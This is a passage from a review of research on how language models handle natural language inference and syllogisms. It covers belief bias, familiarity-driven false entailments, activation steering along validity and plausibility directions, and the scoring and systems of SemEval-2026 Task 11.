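| The two sentences only | 60.0% | 76.8% |
| Plus ConceptNet relations, not grouped | 59.8% | 77.3% |
| Plus the grouped relations in one prompt | 61.5% | 77.4% |
| Four prompts and a decision tree | 63.5% | 77.9% |

Always choosing the more common label would score 58.3%, so Llama 3.2 was close to useless on this set. Adding the relations to the prompt raised accuracy by at most 1.5 points. The full method did better, but its decision tree was trained on labelled examples, which the model alone did not have. Taking a majority vote of the four answers gave almost no improvement on SICK, another NLI dataset.

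The tree may therefore have learned how a dataset uses its labels, or how to correct a model's preference for one answer. A fair comparison would give the same kind of tree four answers obtained without ConceptNet. The added knowledge is also sometimes wrong. In the paper's example, the relations include the claim that a long-sleeved white shirt is a T-shirt.

Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, argues more broadly that language models remain well short of people at inference across different subjects. The paper relies on older evidence, namely two studies of BERT from 2019 and 2021 and a 2024 study by Mobashir Sadat and Cornelia Caragea that used sentence pairs from computer science papers. In the 2024 study, experts had an estimated F1 score of 89, non-experts 80 and RoBERTa 77. Llama 2, released in 2023, was the better of the study's two prompted language models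 and scored 52 when given three examples.

Those figures show that Llama 2 did poorly on this task, but they can't support a conclusion about the models of 2026. They also give little support to Lappin's view that accuracy drops quickly outside the training domain, because RoBERTa lost only about two points on branches of computer science it hadn't been trained on.

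## 2022–2026: Arguments judged by plausibility instead of validity

NLI's gold labels record what a normal reader would conclude, so a strictly logical answer can be marked wrong. From 2022, several groups gave language models the stricter task of deciding whether an argument is valid. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, regardless of whether the conclusion is believable.

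Most of these tests use syllogisms. A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion, and each statement relates two of three terms with "all", "no", "some" or "some are not". *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) gives an example of each combination of validity and plausibility, and defines a plausible conclusion as one that is true in the real world.

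| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All labradors are canines. All labradors are dogs. So some dogs are canines. | All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats. |
| Invalid | **The dangerous case:** No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. So some dogs are canines. | All dogs are labradors. Some labradors are not canines. So no dogs are canines. |

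An invalid argument with a plausible conclusion is dangerous because nothing prompts the reader to check it. Changing the terms exposes the fault. "No roses are cats, no hammers are cats, so some roses are hammers" has the same form as the argument about dogs, but its conclusion is obviously false. Someone who accepts the argument about dogs reaches a true conclusion, but may accept the same form again when the conclusion sounds right but is false.

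### Belief bias in people

People often judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows, a tendency psychologists call belief bias. *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) reports three experiments in which people judging syllogisms tended to accept believable conclusions and reject unbelievable ones. Futility Closet's *Logic and Belief* (2015) gives acceptance rates from the study. When the conclusion was believable, 92% of people accepted it, whether or not it followed. When it was unbelievable, 46% accepted it if it followed and 8% if it didn't.

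Believability therefore raised acceptance by 46 points for valid arguments and by 84 points for invalid ones. Evans and colleagues report that the bias was consistently stronger on invalid arguments, and that logic also had a substantial effect. In the rates above, logic made a difference only when the conclusion was unbelievable, as if people examined the argument only when they disbelieved its conclusion.

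### The same bias in language models

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave the same problems to people and to language models in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024). They posted a first version in 2022 as *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*. A content effect is any influence of a problem's subject matter on a judgment that should depend only on the problem's logical form. Belief bias is one example.

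The researchers wrote new problems because models might have seen the published ones in training. Each logical form came in one version that agreed with common beliefs, one that violated them, and one that used nonsense words, such as "kleegs are smaller than feps". There were 48 believable and 48 unbelievable syllogisms, and half of each set were valid. In the main experiment, 625 people each answered one question from each of three tasks, so nobody could improve with practice. The five models were Chinchilla, three versions of PaLM 2, and GPT-3.5.

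People and all five models judged syllogisms more accurately when the believability of the conclusion matched the validity of the argument. Both mainly erred by calling an invalid argument valid because its conclusion was believable. Validity affected most models' answers more when the conclusion was unbelievable, as it does for people. The exceptions were Chinchilla and the medium-sized PaLM 2, whose answers depended mainly on content whether or not the conclusion was believable.

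Believability had no measurable effect on accuracy in an easier task, a simple form of NLI. One question began "If puddles are bigger than seas, then", and the choices were that seas are bigger or smaller than puddles. People and models got nearly all of these questions right. But the models were generally less confident when the conclusion contradicted common beliefs, so a bias can be present without causing errors if the inference is easy enough.

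The third task was a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. To test the rule, you have to turn over D and 7, but most people choose D and 3. Many more choose the right cards when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. The models also did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones. The larger models generally beat the human participants, who did no better than chance overall.

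Lampinen and colleagues suggest two possible origins for the bias, but the experiments can't distinguish between them. Models may copy the bias from the people who wrote their training text, or they may develop it independently because most text describes believable situations, so favoring believable conclusions helps predict the next word.

### Hypotheses the model already believes

The puddle question suggests that simple NLI is fairly safe from this bias, but its sentences are about puddles and seas, not facts that a model might have memorised. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested models on hypotheses that had probably appeared in their training data. It used pairs of short statements that mention the same two people, places or things, such as "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" and "George Bush is a politician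 from Texas".

The main experiment had three steps:

1. Ask the model whether the hypothesis alone is true, false or unknown. This shows whether the model already holds it to be true.
2. Replace the premise's verb phrase with a random one that fits the same kinds of things. In the example, the premise becomes "George Bush resided in Texas".
3. Ask whether the new premise entails the hypothesis. The answer should now almost always be no.

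The models still answered "entailment" about twice as often when they already treated the hypothesis as true. McKenna and colleagues checked the random premises manually and found that 9.6% happened to entail the hypothesis. These cases could explain the result only if they were concentrated among the hypotheses the models already treated as true.

They also divided the original pairs by whether familiarity pointed to the right answer. "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", and the second sentence is common in every model's training data, so a model that relies on familiarity gets this pair right. It also accepts the reverse pair, which is wrong because a company can own another without having bought it. The last three columns of the table show how well each model separated entailments from the rest, on a scale where 0 is random and 100 is perfect.

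| Model | False entailments for familiar hypotheses, compared with unfamiliar | Familiarity points to the right answer | Familiarity points to the wrong answer | Wrong answer, names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 1.9 times as many | 65.5 | 8.1 | 34.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.2 times as many | 85.0 | 10.8 | 18.8 |
| PaLM 540B | 2.0 times as many | 79.1 | 31.5 | 46.6 |

LLaMA and GPT-3.5 scored close to chance on pairs where familiarity pointed to the wrong answer. All three models improved on these pairs when McKenna and colleagues replaced the names with labels such as "location X", which suggests that the names had triggered recall. The models also gave many fewer correct answers when other well-known names replaced the originals. GPT-3.5 identified 92.3% of the real entailments with the original names but only 55.3% with the new ones, although "exports tons of" entails "exports" whatever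 the country and the product. Instructing the models to ignore memorised information made little difference.

The effect was smaller on the more varied pairs from the 2005 entailment competition. The gap in scores between pairs where familiarity helped and pairs where it misled was 37 points for GPT-3.5, 25 for LLaMA and 4 for PaLM.

With the names hidden, the models relied more on another shortcut. They were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to judge that a random premise entailed the hypothesis if the premise's verb phrase was the rarer of the two in books. Rarer phrases tend to be more specific, and specific statements often entail general ones, as "sprint" entails "run". A model that uses this shortcut can therefore be right fairly often without understanding the phrases.

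A classifier that guesses from the hypothesis alone also ignores the premise, but for a different reason. According to *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024), the classifier learned patterns in labeled data, while large language models are biased by facts they absorbed in pretraining. Removing the words by which crowdworkers gave away the label from a test would therefore not remove the language models' bias.

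### When plausibility is a reasonable guide

One can object that everyday NLI involves judging what is most likely true, partly from background knowledge. Anyone who knows who George Bush is would say that he is probably a politician from Texas, regardless of the premise about where he lived. A model that answers "entailment" has arguably applied the loose definition correctly.

Relying on plausibility can make sense even when the question is about validity. Suppose a reader judges an argument's logic correctly 70% of the time, and 80% of the arguments with believable conclusions in ordinary text are valid. Of 100 such arguments, 24 of the 80 valid ones will look invalid to the reader, as will 14 of the 20 invalid ones. So 24 of the 38 that look invalid, or 63%, are actually valid, and the reader will be right more often by accepting them.

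The figures are invented, but they show why the same habit fails in these tests. The test designers make half of the believable arguments invalid, so believability is no guide to validity. Only 30% of the arguments that look invalid would then be valid, and the reader should trust the check. The habit is also unnecessary in ordinary text if the check is right 95% of the time, because only 17% of the believable arguments that look invalid would then be valid. Lampinen and colleagues similarly suggest, without the arithmetic, that content effects may help people and models in the situations they usually meet.

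The objection is sound for ordinary reading, but it doesn't cover cases where someone needs to know what a particular text supports. Background knowledge should fill gaps in the premise, as it did for the cardinal shot in Guadalajara, but shouldn't replace it. McKenna and colleagues give the example of a program that answers employees' questions from a company's rulebook. If the program accepts an answer because its training data contained something similar, it may attribute to the company a rule that isn't in the book. The objection also doesn't apply when a model has been told to judge validity alone, provided it interpreted the instruction correctly.

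### Directions for validity and plausibility

Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for the source of the bias inside the models. They filled each of the 64 ways of combining two premises in a syllogism with ten sets of related words, such as labradors, dogs and canines. They made a plausible and an implausible version of each, for a total of 1,280 syllogisms. They tested ten open-weight models from the Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The table gives two models' accuracy when they answered immediately and when they first reasoned step by step.

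| Argument | Qwen2.5-32B, at once | Qwen2.5-32B, with reasoning | Qwen3-14B, at once | Qwen3-14B, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 100.0% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 95.3% |
| Valid, implausible | 60.9% | 93.1% | 60.9% | 92.5% |
| Invalid, plausible | 67.5% | 86.6% | 90.8% | 99.1% |
| Invalid, implausible | 98.0% | 100.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |

Without reasoning, both models made most of their errors where logic and plausibility conflict. Unlike Evans's participants, they wrongly rejected valid arguments with false conclusions more often than they wrongly accepted invalid arguments with true conclusions.

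At each layer, a model represents the text it has read as a long list of numbers. Bertolazzi and colleagues recorded these numbers just before the model gave its answer, and sorted them by the answer, whether or not it was correct:

validity direction = average when the model answers "valid" − average when it answers "invalid"

They then showed the models the conclusions alone, asked whether each was true, and did the same:

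plausibility direction = average when the model answers "true" − average when it answers "false"

To test whether a direction affects the model's answers, they used a method called steering, in which they added the direction to the model's activations on a new problem, or subtracted it, and checked whether the answer flipped. In the late layers of Qwen2.5-32B, steering with each direction flipped nearly all the answers on its own task. In the early layers, it flipped almost none.

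The two directions were similar, with an average cosine similarity between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the model and prompt (0 would mean they are unrelated). The validity direction was much less similar to two control directions, one for whether a request is harmless and one for whether a word is more general than another. Its cosine similarity to these controls was between −0.17 and 0.13.

As an invented example, suppose two numbers represent a model's internal state. They average (4, 1) for "valid" and (1, 1) for "invalid", so the validity direction is (3, 0). They average (4, 5) for "true" and (1, 1) for "false", so the plausibility direction is (3, 4). The cosine similarity between the two directions is 0.6. If the model is at (1, 1), about to answer "invalid", adding the plausibility direction moves it to (4, 5). Its first number now matches the average for "valid", so the model answers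 "valid" although the argument's logic hasn't changed.

In some late layers of the real models, steering along the plausibility direction flipped many validity judgments, and steering along the validity direction flipped many truth judgments. Content effects also tended to be larger for models and prompts where the two directions were more similar.

This is good evidence that the two judgments share some internal mechanisms. But the directions come from just before the model answers "valid" or "true", so part of their similarity may reflect a general tendency to approve of a statement. The controls don't rule this out, because calling a word more general isn't a form of approval, and harmlessness concerns requests, not statements. Another kind of correctness, such as grammar, would be a better control.

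The similarity between the two directions also can't explain why reasoning helps, as Bertolazzi and colleagues acknowledge. When models reasoned first, the content effect was much smaller, but the directions were about as similar as before. Bertolazzi and colleagues don't show why the directions are similar, but they suspect it is because most valid arguments in training text have true premises, so models are trained on few valid arguments with false conclusions.

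They used the finding to reduce the bias. They subtracted the average representation on the truth task from the average on the validity task, multiplied the result by 1.5 and added it at one layer. On a scale where 1 means that plausibility fully decides the answer, Qwen2.5-32B's content effect fell from 0.35 to 0.07, while its accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. For Qwen3-14B they report a rise in accuracy from 86.5% to 96.7%, but the second figure is the same as the model's accuracy with step-by-step reasoning and may be an error.

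### SemEval-2026 Task 11

In early 2026, teams competed to build systems free of this bias in Task 11 of SemEval-2026, part of a yearly series of language processing competitions. The organisers provided 960 English syllogisms for training, divided almost evenly among the four combinations of validity and plausibility. One invalid syllogism with a plausible conclusion argues that every canine is a mammal because not all canines are fish and no fish are mammals. The competition had four parts: English syllogisms, English syllogisms with irrelevant premises added, syllogisms in twelve languages, and syllogisms in twelve languages with irrelevant premises added.

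The organisers measure the content effect (CE) from a system's accuracy on each combination. With V and I for valid and invalid, and B and U for believable and unbelievable conclusions:

CE = ( |VB − VU| + |IB − IU| + |VB − IB| + |VU − IU| ) / 4

For Qwen2.5-32B without reasoning, the four differences are 39.1, 30.5, 32.5 and 37.1 points, so CE is 34.8. Only the first two compare believable with unbelievable arguments. The other two compare valid with invalid ones, so a system biased toward answering "invalid" also gets a high CE.

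The ranking combines CE with accuracy:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

The scoring formula uses CE in percentage points, and entering it as a fraction would greatly change the score. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues, 2026) reports 95.29% accuracy, a CE of 3.21 and an official score of 39.08. With CE in percentage points, the formula gives 95.29 / (1 + ln 4.21), or about 39.1. With CE as a fraction, 0.0321, it would give about 92. Percentage points also reproduce the score of Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), who had 96.34% accuracy and a CE of 2.15, since 96.34 / (1 + ln 3.15) is about 44.9.

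The English test had only 191 syllogisms. The second system got 184 right and the first got 182, but the second scored almost six points higher. The score is even more sensitive near the top. A system with no errors scores 100, but one wrong answer lowers accuracy to 99.5% and raises CE to about 1, which reduces the score to about 58.

Kartáč and colleagues also calculated the CE that an unbiased system would show by chance. If it has the same true accuracy a (as a fraction) on all four combinations, with N test items in each, then on average:

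expected CE ≈ 200 × √( a(1 − a) / (πN) )

With 98% accuracy and 48 items per combination, this is about 2.3, enough to cut the score below 50. In a comparison of the competition's English results with simulated unbiased systems, only four submissions had a CE too high to be explained by chance. Most differences in rank are therefore weak evidence of which system is less biased.

### Solvers and retrained models

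The published systems used two main approaches. Some had a language model translate the argument into logic, then used a program with fixed rules to check its validity. Others trained a model on many syllogisms whose content didn't indicate whether they were valid.

| System | What decides validity | Accuracy | CE | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu, He and colleagues (2026) | Look-up in a list of the 24 valid forms | 100% | 0 | 100 |
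| Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* | Retrained NLI classifier | 100% | 0 | 100 |
| Li and colleagues | Retrained Qwen2.5-7B | 96.3% | 2.15 | 44.9 |
| Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* | Vote of five prompted models, with a solver for close votes | 94.3% | 2.85 | 41.9 |
| Kartáč and colleagues | Theorem prover | 95.3% | 3.21 | 39.1 |
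| *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) | Small models trained on logical notation | – | – | 27.8 |

The figures for Akinfaderin and Diallo are averages over held-out parts of the training data, not results on the competition's test.

Kartáč and colleagues used Qwen3 4B, a small reasoning model, to turn each sentence into a formula, and a theorem prover to decide whether the conclusion follows. On 500 of the training syllogisms, this got 95.8% right with a CE of 2.3. When the same model judged the arguments by itself, accuracy was 84.2% and CE was 14.7. When it wrote the formulas and then judged them without the prover, accuracy fell to 79.2% and CE rose to 20.2. So the model was much better at translating arguments than at judging them.

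A solver's verdict depends only on the formulas it receives, so an argument's plausibility can't affect that step. But the solver can't correct a bad translation. Akinfaderin and Diallo found that their solver alone got 97.6% of the invalid arguments right but only 52.2% of the valid ones. In one case, the translating model seems to have mistranslated the double negative in "There are no humans that are not made of glass". Such a mistake usually makes a valid argument invalid but leaves an invalid one invalid.

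That solver's results also show a flaw in the competition's measure. Believability made almost no difference to the solver's accuracy, which was 50.5% on valid arguments with believable conclusions and 53.9% on those with unbelievable ones. On invalid arguments, the figures were 98.0% and 97.2%. Its CE was still 26.3, a score that suggests severe bias, because it answered "invalid" too often.

Akinfaderin and Diallo therefore used the solver only when five prompted models split three to two, as they did on 76 of the 960 syllogisms. The solver overturned 30 of these votes, 19 correctly and 11 wrongly. Accuracy on the dangerous combination rose from 90.2% to 94.5%. The overall score rose by less than three points, which is smaller than the variation of about five or six points between parts of the data. In all 11 wrong reversals, the solver rejected a valid argument, and eight of those arguments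 had unbelievable content. These cases are too few to prove anything, but they suggest that belief may still affect the translation.

A solver also can't determine what an English sentence means. Kartáč and colleagues attributed six of their system's ten test errors to differences between kinds of logic. One training premise is "It is not true that any flower is a plant". They took it to mean that some flowers aren't plants, while the organisers took it to mean that none are. Another training argument concludes that some animals are birds because every bird is an animal. The conclusion follows if any birds exist, but the dataset labels the argument invalid because it lacks the standard structure of a syllogism.

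Shaikh and colleagues got perfect scores on the first three parts of the competition without a solver. They started from DeBERTa models, most of which had already been trained on NLI. For the first part, they expanded the training set to 23,524 syllogisms using a program that fills every logical form with related words, unrelated words or meaningless symbols. They also designed training objectives to penalise bias, but ordinary training on the expanded set was enough for a perfect score on the English test.

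This fits the pattern from HANS and the semantic fragments, where models also mastered a templated test after training on similar templates. Syllogisms have a small, fixed number of forms, so a model can learn to recognise them without a general ability to judge arguments. On the fourth part, with twelve languages and irrelevant premises, accuracy fell to 89.1%. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) also reduces arguments to their structure before judging them. The same limit applies to any system built around that structure, because most arguments outside logic textbooks leave premises unstated and don't come in one of 24 valid forms.

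### Reasoning step by step

Letting a model reason before it answers can reduce the content effect without a solver or a special training set. In experiments by Bertolazzi and colleagues, it reduced Qwen2.5-32B's content effect from 0.35 to 0.10 and Qwen3-14B's from 0.21 to less than 0.02. Both models' accuracy on valid arguments with implausible conclusions rose by more than 30 percentage points. Most of Qwen2.5-32B's remaining bias was on invalid arguments with plausible conclusions, 13% of which it still accepted. Lampinen and colleagues had found that reasoning sometimes helped older models too, particularly when the prompt included worked examples of the required kind of reasoning.

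Reasoning doesn't always remove the bias. Kartáč and colleagues used Qwen3 4B, which is trained to reason at length, and it still had a CE of 14.7 when it judged arguments alone. By their formula, an unbiased system with the same accuracy would average about 3.7 on that many items. Akinfaderin and Diallo report that adding reasoning to the worked examples in the prompt raised Llama 4 Maverick's CE from 3.8 to 10.1. The increase may be partly chance, because they used only 200 syllogisms, and an unbiased model with 85% accuracy would average 5.7 on that many.

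These studies mostly tested small or older models, and none reports how the leading models of late 2026 judge syllogisms. Anyone who claims that language models in general reason invalidly also has to account for the mathematical proofs by AI systems that have passed the checks of Lean, a program that verifies every step.
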